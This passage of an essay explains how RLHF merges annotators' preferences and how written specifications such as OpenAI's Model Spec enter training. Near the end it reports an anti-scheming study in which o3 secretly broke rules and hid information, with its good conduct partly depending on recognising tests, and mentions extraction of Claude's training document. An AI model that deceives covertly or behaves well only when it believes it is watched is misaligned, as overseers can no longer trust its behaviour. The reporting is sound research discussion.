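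One proposed audit would look for signs that strained annotators had shaped a model's behaviour. It would give models 200 prompts, divided equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. For each response, an auditor would measure features such as how early it validates the user's feelings and how much validation it offers for each piece of practical advice. If strained annotators had shaped the model, these features should be strongest in replies to distressed users. A general rise in warmth would count against the hypothesis.

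A pilot on three versions of Tülu 3 has been planned but not yet run. Even a clear result would not show that strain on annotators was the cause, because a company might have deliberately trained its model to comfort distressed users. A proper test would need either records of what each annotator saw and chose over time, which only companies and their vendors hold, or an experiment that varied working conditions.

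### Wishes that a choice can't express

Even a rested annotator with settled views can say very little by choosing A or B. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied what people say in their own words. PRISM's organisers had asked English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries to write two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave. The answers averaged 40 words. One researcher sorted them all using a list of values adapted from earlier psychological research, and a second independently sorted a tenth of them. They agreed moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

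Truthfulness was the most common request, made in 49% of answers, and no other value was requested in more than 23%. But participants meant different things by it. Some wanted the model to present every side and let them decide, some wanted the consensus of experts, and others wanted facts that people find unwelcome. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% were in favour, 33% were against and the rest had mixed feelings.

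Many wishes came with conditions. One participant wrote that the model should "never sound human, unless otherwise asked". This person would presumably choose a dry response over a chatty one, and the label would not include the exception. A dataset could capture the exception only if someone had thought to include prompts that ask for a chatty reply. Other distinctions would be lost however many pairs the dataset contained. Two people produce the same label if one chooses a cautious response because they like it and the other would rather have the blunt one but chooses caution because they think it is better for society.

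Survey participants wrote down whatever came to mind first, so someone who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted. Few participants were from Africa, South America and much of Asia.

People can also choose responses that conflict with what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most errors. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a user who wants the truth above all and doesn't notice an error will still teach the reward model to favour it.

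## What follows when a small group's preferences shape a model that everyone uses?

A company that trains one model on its annotators' pooled choices has to turn their disagreements into a single pattern of behaviour. It may never decide how, because the training formulas do so by default. Suppose annotators compare short answers with long ones and choose the short answer 60% of the time. The fitted reward for short answers is then higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

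### How 60% becomes 98%

The effect of that gap depends on $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Training multiplies the odds of a short answer by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model gave short and long answers equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the odds become 1.5 to 1, and the policy gives short answers 60% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the policy gives short answers 98% of the time, so users who share the minority's preference for long answers get one in about every 59 replies.

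| How often the reference model gives a short answer | Policy, $\beta$ = 1 | Policy, $\beta$ = 0.5 | Policy, $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 37% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, where the trained policy virtually ignores the minority's preferences. They show that a policy is guaranteed to reproduce the annotators' proportions only if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model favours neither response. With no penalty ($\beta = 0$), the ideal policy always gives the majority's answer, even if the majority is only 51%.

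In the bottom row of the table, the reference model is lopsided enough to override the majority even with $\beta$ at 0.1. Xiao and colleagues looked for this in Llama 2 7B and the smaller OPT 1.3B. When they generated two responses to the same prompt, the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is the cause, because each extra token lowers a response's probability. But this compares exact wordings. A model can assign a particular long answer far less probability than a particular short one and still give long answers half the time, because there are so many ways to write a long answer.

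Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that a response preferred 60% of the time is produced 60% of the time. When the bonus applied to all possible text, it led to unnatural writing, including an answer that kept repeating itself, so they restricted it to responses that are reasonably probable under the reference model. With $\beta$ at 1, the restricted version reduced the KL divergence between the preferences of Llama 2 7B and those of its reward model from 2.23 to 1.57, and more than doubled the average length of the responses.

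It isn't obvious that a policy should match the annotators' proportions. Suppose 60% of users, like 60% of annotators, prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones. A policy that gives short answers at random 60% of the time gives users the kind they prefer in 52% of replies (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a policy that always gives short answers does so in 60%. Amplifying the majority therefore pleases more people per reply, but it disappoints the same people every time. On questions of fact, few people would want a model to reproduce the minority view. In the boiling-water example, matching the annotators would mean giving the wrong answer 27% of the time. The difficulty is that developers typically apply one value of $\beta$ to questions of both fact and taste.

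### When there are more than two options

With only two options, the one that most annotators choose gets the higher reward. With three or more, it may not. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that training a reward model on pooled choices ranks the options by a voting rule called the Borda count. For an option $a$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$, they define it as

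$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

where $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$. An option ranks highly if it does well on average against all the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the result with five people's favourite colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. In the traditional version of the Borda count, each person gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five people rank blue first.

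Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these preferences has the same effect. Blue beats both red and green 60–40, while red beats green 100–0. On the single scale that best fits all three results, red scores 0.31 above blue, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although 60% prefer blue. If the reference model named the colours equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy answers "red" about 95% of the time.

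Green is nobody's favourite, but leaving it out of every comparison changes the winner to blue. Whoever selects the responses that annotators see can therefore change the ranking without altering a label. Annotators can also change it by misreporting their preferences. If blue's three supporters claim to prefer green to red, the scores become 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes how annotators can also exaggerate the strength of a preference. Someone who slightly prefers one response, and would honestly choose it six times in ten, can choose it every time. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but people who vote on public websites might.

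The Borda count also ignores how much an option matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to American universities. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and the information is worth 10 points to each of them, while it annoys every other user by 1 point. Mentioning the grant is then worth 1.2 points per user on average. But 80% of the choices favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores leaving it out higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. The labels would be the same whether the information was worth 1 point or 1,000 points to each low-income student.

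Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Pooled training does rank options by average benefit if people's differences from the average follow the same pattern for every option, as random mistakes might. The Pell Grant doesn't meet that condition because its value varies much more between people than the value of most advice does. Giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always an improvement, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

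Distributional preference learning is a way to detect disagreements between annotators. The reward model gives each response a range of scores instead of one, and a wide range suggests that annotators may have judged the response by different standards. The test used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labels record which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. On jailbreak prompts, which people design to get around a model's safety training, a standard reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the unsafe response 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that judged each response by the low end of its range did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. But the developer still has to choose how to settle disagreements, and using the low end of the range is one such choice.

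### What the theorems settle

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its best-known result, published by Kenneth Arrow in 1951, is that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the group's ranking of two options shouldn't depend on what people think of a third. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls such results suggestive for RLHF but not decisive. Every rule has some flaw, but the results don't show that all rules are equally bad or that a developer might as well keep the one it has.

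A group's preferences can also be circular, and so impossible to fit on a single scale, even when each member is consistent. If one person ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows, if nothing restricts what they may prefer. How often this happens with real annotators has to be measured. The same paper cites a more reassuring result, that RLHF respects majority preferences when a single annotator labels each comparison, as was usual for InstructGPT. This result and the Borda result rest on different assumptions about the labels, so neither can replace examining an actual dataset.

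Developers could adopt a different rule. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes earlier work that obtained some of the missing guarantees this way. The maximal lottery in the title of *Jackpot!* picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative would beat the result in a majority vote. It always picks blue in the colour example, because blue beats both rivals. It always leaves the grant out in the Pell Grant example, because most users prefer that. A rule that protects the worst-off group would include the grant, but might also give a small group a veto over everyone else. People can work out these consequences mathematically, but they still have to decide which are acceptable.

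The theorems also take the voters as given. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if a company pools the labels of unrepresentative contractors, the policy optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". Applying a fairer rule to the same contractors' labels would still leave out everyone else's preferences.

### Whose opinions do models reflect?

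In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used OpinionQA, their collection of Pew Research Center survey questions, to compare language models' answers with those of the American public. Xiao and colleagues report that the models often gave more than 99% of the probability to the most common opinion. Preference collapse would look like this, but the result alone doesn't show that the training formula caused it.

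Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used the same questions to test seven open reward models. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 questions, and Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How well they matched depended mostly on the reward model, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was similar for all seven, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and least matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Prompts intended to steer the models towards a particular group didn't correct this.

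Few people would have predicted this result from the backgrounds of InstructGPT's annotators, most of whom had degrees. It comes from different reward models, but it is still a reason not to infer a model's opinions from its annotators' backgrounds. The method may also explain part of the result, because a reward model that gives every answer a similar score will match a divided group better than a united one, whatever the group believes.

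*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbot responses instead of survey answers. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and picked one of four responses to each. The team had chosen three of the responses to vary along known dimensions of people's values, mainly traditional versus secular values and an emphasis on economic and physical security versus self-expression.

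In every country, people's preferences were spread widely around the middle. The team then had 21 leading language models answer the same prompts in English. Nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

The other 59% wouldn't necessarily dislike the models' answers. The fourth response was an ordinary one from Llama 3.3, and the main analysis leaves out cases where people chose it. GPT-4o classified the models' answers, and it was right 80% to 91% of the time on responses with known labels. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and security-minded answers. Since the study measured finished models, it can't show how much of the skew comes from annotators and how much from pretraining or the developers'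 own decisions.

### Three roles for an annotator

Whether such a skew is unfair depends on the annotators' intended role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that developers often confuse.

In the first, which Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the developer's judgement to cases that the developer has no time to consider. The developer has no reason to defer to an annotator it thinks is wrong. In the second, annotators supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about what a community believes, such as whether people find a joke offensive. A developer who ignores them may be making a mistake. In the third, annotators have authority, acting as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". The developer should follow their decision because of whom they represent, even if it disagrees.

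Each role calls for a different way of collecting feedback and supports a different complaint.

| Role | Whom to select | How to check the labels | How to combine them | What an outsider can complain about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Compare them with the developer's own labels | A single verdict will usually do, with disagreement treated as noise | Not that the annotators are unrepresentative |
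| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | See whether annotators agree | A majority verdict may be enough | Nobody asked the people best placed to notice a harm |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Don't expect agreement with each other or the developer | Keep the percentages | The sample misrepresents the community |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Don't expect agreement with each other or the developer | Argue separately for a fair rule, starting from majority rule | Some people had no fair share in the decision |

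InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension, because of its screening test and its researchers' statement that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. On this view, people who object that the 40 annotators didn't represent the public misunderstand the annotators' job. The better objection is that OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to decide. Anthropic's early work is closer to the evidence role, because the company let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by how often they agreed.

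Feedback can fail to serve its purpose when it is unclear whose views annotators should represent. If a company wants to know what a community finds offensive but dismisses annotators who disagree with its staff, it will mostly learn what its staff find offensive. Vague instructions cause a similar problem, because annotators asked to pick the more "harmless" response may not know whether to follow company policy, public opinion or their own conscience, and will guess differently.

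Coyne is most concerned about companies that describe one role for annotators in public and use another in practice. A company might choose the annotators, write their instructions and overrule the answers it dislikes, then say that the public decided how its model behaves. The annotators would seem responsible for any harm, although the company kept most of the control. Coyne suggests calling this "responsibility laundering".

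Coyne recommends separate processes for separate questions. Annotators could extend the developer's judgement on tone, supply evidence on medical accuracy and offensiveness, and have authority over whether a model should take sides on a political controversy. This would cost more, and, as Coyne acknowledges, somebody would still have to decide how much each process should count when the one for helpfulness favours one response and the one for harmlessness favours another. Annotators could play any of the same three roles in that decision.

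The authority role is the hardest to put into practice. Coyne argues that annotators gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by them. For a chatbot with users in most countries, it is unclear which population that is. The developer also usually writes the questions and selects the responses, and the colour example shows how much influence this can give the developer.

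### More representative samples

PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of conversations about values, were designed to include more people, and both record who made each choice. Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment at Meta.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 473, from the US and UK | 2,215, from the US, France, Brazil, India and Italy |
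| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |

The main objection to PRISM is that annotators could choose only from the responses they were shown, and the models that wrote those responses tend to give similar ones. Zhang and colleagues ran their own tests on everyday prompts and found that when a typical model wrote four responses in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a security-minded one.

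To test how much this matters, they had GPT-4o relabel PRISM's responses as if every annotator held the same value, such as a preference for tradition, and trained Llama models on these labels. Even then, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the original models only about half the time, which is what chance would produce. The team then replaced the responses with ones from a single model prompted to write four answers representing diverse values. The success rate rose to between 70% and 90%. These results show that the choice of responses can matter more than the choice of annotators, but not whether people would notice the difference, because GPT-4o both labelled the pairs and judged the results.

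Community Alignment uses the more varied kind of response. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people made a choice, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. But it covers only five countries, and its balanced samples match the population on age, gender and ethnicity but not on education or politics. A better sample also doesn't change the training formula, so if a perfectly representative group preferred short answers by 60% to 40%, a policy trained with $\beta$ at 0.1 would still give short answers 98% of the time.

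### Asking the public about the rules

A developer can ask people what rules a model should follow instead of asking them to compare responses. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Saffron Huang and colleagues described in 2024, an outside group chosen to be representative selects the principles, and a language model then applies them when judging responses. Coyne sees this as a mixture of authority and evidence, in which the public has authority over the wording and the model draws on its training text for evidence of what the words mean. The main weakness of this approach is that people who agree on "be respectful" may disagree about what it requires in a particular conversation, and the model's interpretation then decides.

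For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with the rules it had already written in its Model Spec. It found that people largely agreed with them, and it made changes in response to some of the disagreements.

OpenAI wrote the document and decided which disagreements to act on, which matters more than the number of participants. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate the answer to a yes-or-no question to within about three percentage points. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion but had no authority. OpenAI introduced the survey by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such surveys as one of several ways to gather feedback on a document that the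 company continues to revise. Consulting people can expose mistakes and unpopular rules, but the company still makes the final decision.

### A different model for each user

Personalisation seems to avoid the whole problem, because the 60% who like short answers can get short ones and the 40% who like long answers can get long ones. This is hard to argue against for matters of taste, and users can already personalise answers to some extent by asking for longer ones.

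The practical difficulty with personalisation is learning what each person wants. The median annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, spread over many subjects. A simpler method is to guess from a person's demographic group, but current models do this badly. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tested how well language models predict the survey answers of different groups. Replacing the entire description of the group moved the models' answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably in the right direction. The models did worst on race. The study covered simulating opinions, not serving users, but a chatbot that used such predictions to tailor its answers by race would probably misjudge people and offend many of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists personalisation as one of several alternatives to pooled training, and describes some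 of this research as still at the preprint stage.

Even accurate personalisation would settle some questions badly. A user who likes hearing that they are right would get a more flattering model, and a user who wanted help with a fraud would get a model more willing to give it, even though the fraud would harm someone else. Developers therefore need limits that apply to every user, and they would still have to set them using pooled preferences, public consultation or their own judgement. Personalisation leaves fewer questions that need a common answer, but those are likely to be the most contested.

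### Choosing values and owning them

A developer might reasonably conclude that it should choose the values itself and admit it. Coyne gives two main arguments for this. The first is that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks, much as a newspaper does in its house style. The second is that if annotators only extend the company's judgement, the company remains fully responsible for the result and can't defend a harmful answer by saying that a representative panel preferred it.

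This approach would also let the developer ask annotators a clear question, correct their mistakes without pretending to defer to them, and give a reason when someone objects to a rule. A public panel's vote may have no single reason behind it, because members of the majority may have voted for different reasons.

The usual objection to letting a small group's preferences shape a model that everyone uses is that a few people decide for everyone else, which Coyne describes as a risk of elitism and paternalism. The risk is small for tone and much greater for how a model discusses an election or whom it refuses to help. It would be easier to accept if people who disliked one company's values could switch to a model with different ones, but nearly all of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned the same way, even though they came from various developers. A user who wanted more traditional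 answers in English would have had few alternatives.

To take responsibility for a set of values, a developer must also know what they are. If it has expressed them only by approving thousands of annotators' choices, neither the developer nor its critics can be sure which values it has endorsed.

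## Would written principles supply the reasons that preferences leave out?

A developer can write down how a model should behave and train the model on that text, so that less has to be inferred from annotators' choices. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a business plan for a tobacco company and gets a lecture on ethics. If the model learned only from preference pairs, the user could read thousands of them without finding out whether anyone intended the lecture. But OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, covers this request. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) reproduces the example, in which a compliant response provides the plan and a response that first demands an ethical justification is a violation, so the user can quote that passage in a complaint.

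OpenAI argues that a public text helps people tell whether a surprising behaviour is intended or a mistake, and that it forces the company to make any change of policy explicit. It also wants rules precise enough that when one person writes an answer, another can clearly tell whether it follows them. Principles that researchers infer from choices people have already made come too late to provide some of these benefits, whereas people can dispute a written rule before anyone trains a model on it.

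### How a rule gets into training

Anthropic introduced the best-known method in 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues started with a model trained to be helpful, even with harmful requests. They gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then asked it to criticise each answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer. The rewritten answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of responses, and a language model judged which response in each pair better fitted a randomly drawn principle. The team trained a reward model on these judgements and on human judgements of helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning.

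The reward model receives the judge's labels without the principles behind them, just as it receives annotators' labels without their reasons. Suppose the judge puts the chance that response A is better at 90% under a principle about privacy and 30% under one about honesty, and each principle is used half the time. The average is 60%, so the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.41, the same as it would from annotators who split 60–40 in favour of A. A developer can record which principle was used for each label, which would help an auditor but wouldn't change what the reward model learns.

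*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained models to reason about safety rules before answering. The team gave a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant safety policy, and it wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also had the policy, graded the results, and the team kept the good ones. They then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples, so that it learned to recall the rules when they weren't in the prompt. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the grader still had the policy, but the team now hid the reasoning from it to avoid rewarding the model for reasoning that merely looked good.

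Developers can also grade responses against a list of written criteria, or rubric, often one written for a single prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used such grades for reinforcement learning. In one version of the method, a language model checks each criterion separately and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. An invented rubric for the question about cooking beans at high altitude might look like this.

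| Criterion | Points | One-line reply | Full paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to boil the beans hard before simmering | 5 | No | Yes |
| Allows extra time for the altitude | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses no more words than necessary | 2 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Anyone can see why the paragraph wins, which a preference label would not show. They can also see that the one-line reply would win by 0.64 to 0.57 if brevity were worth 6 points instead of 2. Whoever sets the points makes the same trade-off that an annotator makes silently, but other people can read and challenge it. The policy still learns from the total.

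### What the companies claim for their documents

OpenAI organised the current Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, around five values. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm reduction, honesty and transparency, respect for people's autonomy, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

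OpenAI makes modest claims about the Spec's role in training. It trains models towards the Spec and evaluates them against it, but in March it called the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that the Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, not how OpenAI produces it. OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people to read, and usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledged in October that its models did not yet fully reflect the new version, and said it was exploring training methods that would help them internalise the principles.

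Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training its Claude models and directly shapes their behaviour. The company uses it at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. Much of the text explains why Anthropic wants a behaviour, in the hope that the model will apply the explanation to cases that no rule covers.

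Anthropic is therefore making a causal claim, which implies that a different text would have produced a different model. OpenAI is mainly setting out the standard by which people should judge its models. An auditor would have to compare models trained on different texts to test the causal claim, but would need only the text and a sample of the model's behaviour to check a model against a standard.

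### An order for pad Thai

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an example from the October version. A user asks the model to order chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby, saying "just find a place and put in the order if it's under $20". The model has access to an old email from the user telling another restaurant about a severe peanut allergy, but the user has never mentioned the allergy to the model.

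OpenAI's preferred response is to find a restaurant, mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. One of its two examples of a bad response places the order and ignores the allergy. The other adds the note without asking, which shares the user's private information with someone else.

The Spec's formal way of resolving conflicts is to rank instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. This works well when instructions come from different levels. In one of OpenAI's test prompts, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku and a user asks for three. The model writes one haiku because the developer outranks the user.

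The ranking is less useful in the pad Thai example, because the instruction to order and the default of checking first both have user-level authority. A user can override such a default, but only explicitly, so someone has to decide whether "just find a place and put in the order" is an explicit instruction not to ask. OpenAI's example implies that it isn't, though a reasonable reader might have thought it was.

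The model also has to judge facts that no rule about privacy or harm can settle, such as who a meal is for. Mowshowitz points out that pad Thai normally comes with crushed peanuts, so a person with a severe peanut allergy would be unlikely to order it. The meal may be for someone else, in which case a note about the allergy would be mistaken as well as indiscreet.

Suppose the user had added, "Don't message me, I'm in a meeting," so the model couldn't ask. It could order with the note, which protects the user's health, or without it, which protects their privacy. It could also wait until the meeting ends, which avoids both risks but leaves the user without lunch. Most people would probably add the note. But the model could cite one of the five values to justify any of the three choices, so the citation alone wouldn't show why it had weighed the values as it did.

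Mowshowitz mainly criticises the new version of OpenAI's Spec because many of its examples have answers that several considerations already favour, and so teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI accepts that no text can anticipate everything, and compares the Spec to a constitution that needs case law to interpret it.

OpenAI has deliberately returned some questions to users' preferences. It removed most of the detailed guidance on style from the October version because, as Infobae reports, it thinks style should adapt to each user, using their feedback and context as evidence of what they want. A user who thought the reply about beans was too curt would find less in the Spec to quote than before. A user who complained that the reply left out a safety warning would have more support, because they could cite the value of reducing harm.

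### The room that principles leave

Buyl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much room principles leave for this kind of judgement. They define alignment discretion as annotators' freedom to decide which response is better under a set of principles, and compare it to judges' freedom to interpret the law.

They work out which response better satisfies each principle by itself, then look at which one the annotator chose. If response A better satisfies every relevant principle and the annotator picks B, the choice is arbitrary under those principles. If the principles conflict, either choice is defensible, and many such choices together show which principles the annotator puts first. For example, telling a user who feels tired "Go talk to your doctor now" follows a principle of referring people to experts but might do badly on one about warmth. An annotator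 who repeatedly prefers such responses is ranking expertise above warmth, whether or not anyone wrote that ranking down.

Buyl and colleagues applied this to HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF and concluded that annotators had excessive discretion. They also found that reward models fine-tuned on human preferences can closely mirror that discretion, so an unwritten ranking of principles can pass from annotators to the model. But the annotators had not been told to follow these principles, so a choice that contradicts all of them isn't necessarily careless.

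Discretion remains even when models replace the annotators. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to favour one legitimate value over another, such as fairness over profit. They tested twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on these scenarios and scored how strongly each response favoured either value. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of them.

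Some divergence between companies is expected because they write different rules. The results for five OpenAI models are better evidence about the text itself, because all five were judged against the same Model Spec. In the scenarios where models disagreed most, all five violated the Spec 5 to 13 times as often as in scenarios with less disagreement. The three models that judged compliance also agreed only moderately with each other, often because they interpreted the same passage differently. The team deliberately looked for conflicts, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users run into one, but developers can use them to find passages that need rewriting.

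### How often models follow the text

More recently, Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six OpenAI models on everyday requests, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 specific points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scored each response five times from 1 to 7, using the Spec, the conversation and a short rubric. A median score of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

| Model | Compliant responses |
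|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Even the best model failed on about one prompt in nine, although none of the prompts was meant to trick it. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur. Part of the improvement over GPT-4o comes from judging that older model by rules OpenAI wrote after training it. The highest-scoring model was also the grader, and it may have favoured answers like its own. Researchers checked the rubrics against human verdicts on sample responses, which reduces this risk but doesn't rule it out.

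The rubrics are evidence of how much the Spec leaves open. Guo and Wolfe write that the grader should in theory need only the Spec, but it graded more accurately when each prompt came with a rubric explaining what compliance meant in that case. Models helped write the rubrics, and researchers reviewed them. The grader therefore judged compliance against the published text and 596 small interpretations of it.

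OpenAI gives several explanations for why its models' behaviour differs from the Spec. Training may lag behind a revision, may accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec, and can't cover every situation. A model may also produce the right answers during training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere, which is a problem even if the model has perfect scores.

### Does the rule explain the behaviour?

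A model's behaviour can match a published rule without being caused by it, as an example from OpenAI's own account shows. An earlier version of the Spec advised models to show their working before answering difficult calculations, but OpenAI says that its current models learn to do this through reinforcement learning anyway. An auditor who compared their behaviour with the old rule would find that the two matched, and could easily conclude that the rule was the cause.

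A model's citing a rule does not show that the rule guided its answer. In deliberative alignment, the model learns from examples of reasoning that refer to the policy, so training teaches it to cite the policy. The citation may guide the answer, or it may be a habit that accompanies an answer the model would have given anyway. Written reasoning can similarly leave out the hint that decided a model's answer to a multiple-choice question.

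A model's ability to recite its written principles does little to explain its individual answers. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that wasn't in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. This is unusually good evidence that the document reached the model, but much weaker evidence that any one passage is responsible for any one answer, since people can recite laws that have no influence on how they behave.

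Training with written principles can change behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of principles against deceiving people. Its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore have depended on the model recognising the test, even when its reasoning cited the principles.

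To show that a rule caused a behaviour, a developer could train two copies of a model in the same way, with the rule reversed in one of them, and see whether the behaviour reverses too. If it did, "the model asks before mentioning an allergy because of this rule" would be an auditable reason. Testing is easier when the rule is in the prompt rather than trained into the parameters, because anyone who controls the prompt can delete the rule and ask again.

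### Is a justification enough?

One reply is that accountability has never required knowing the internal process behind a decision. When a council refuses a building permit, a court asks whether the planning rules support the refusal, and doesn't need to know what was going on in the official's brain. Similarly, a user who gets an unwanted lecture about tobacco can hold OpenAI to its own example without knowing which parameters produced the lecture. OpenAI chose the standard and trained and released the model, so it owes the user an explanation.

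I think this reply is right about complaints and wrong about repairs.

Rewriting a rule won't change a behaviour that has some other cause. OpenAI, for instance, traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward rather than a rule. In such cases, the justification is also a poor guide to what the model will do next, because a model that asked about the allergy for some unrelated reason may not ask about a drug interaction.

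With broad rules, a company could also cite one value when the model adds the allergy note and another when it doesn't. The council has the same problem, and courts deal with it partly by comparing cases. If the council refused one applicant because of the height of the building, it should refuse others with equally tall ones. A critic can test a model's stated rule similarly, by changing details that are relevant under the rule and then details that aren't. This checks whether the rule describes a consistent pattern in the model's behaviour, but not whether the written principles produced that pattern.

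### The people who write the rules

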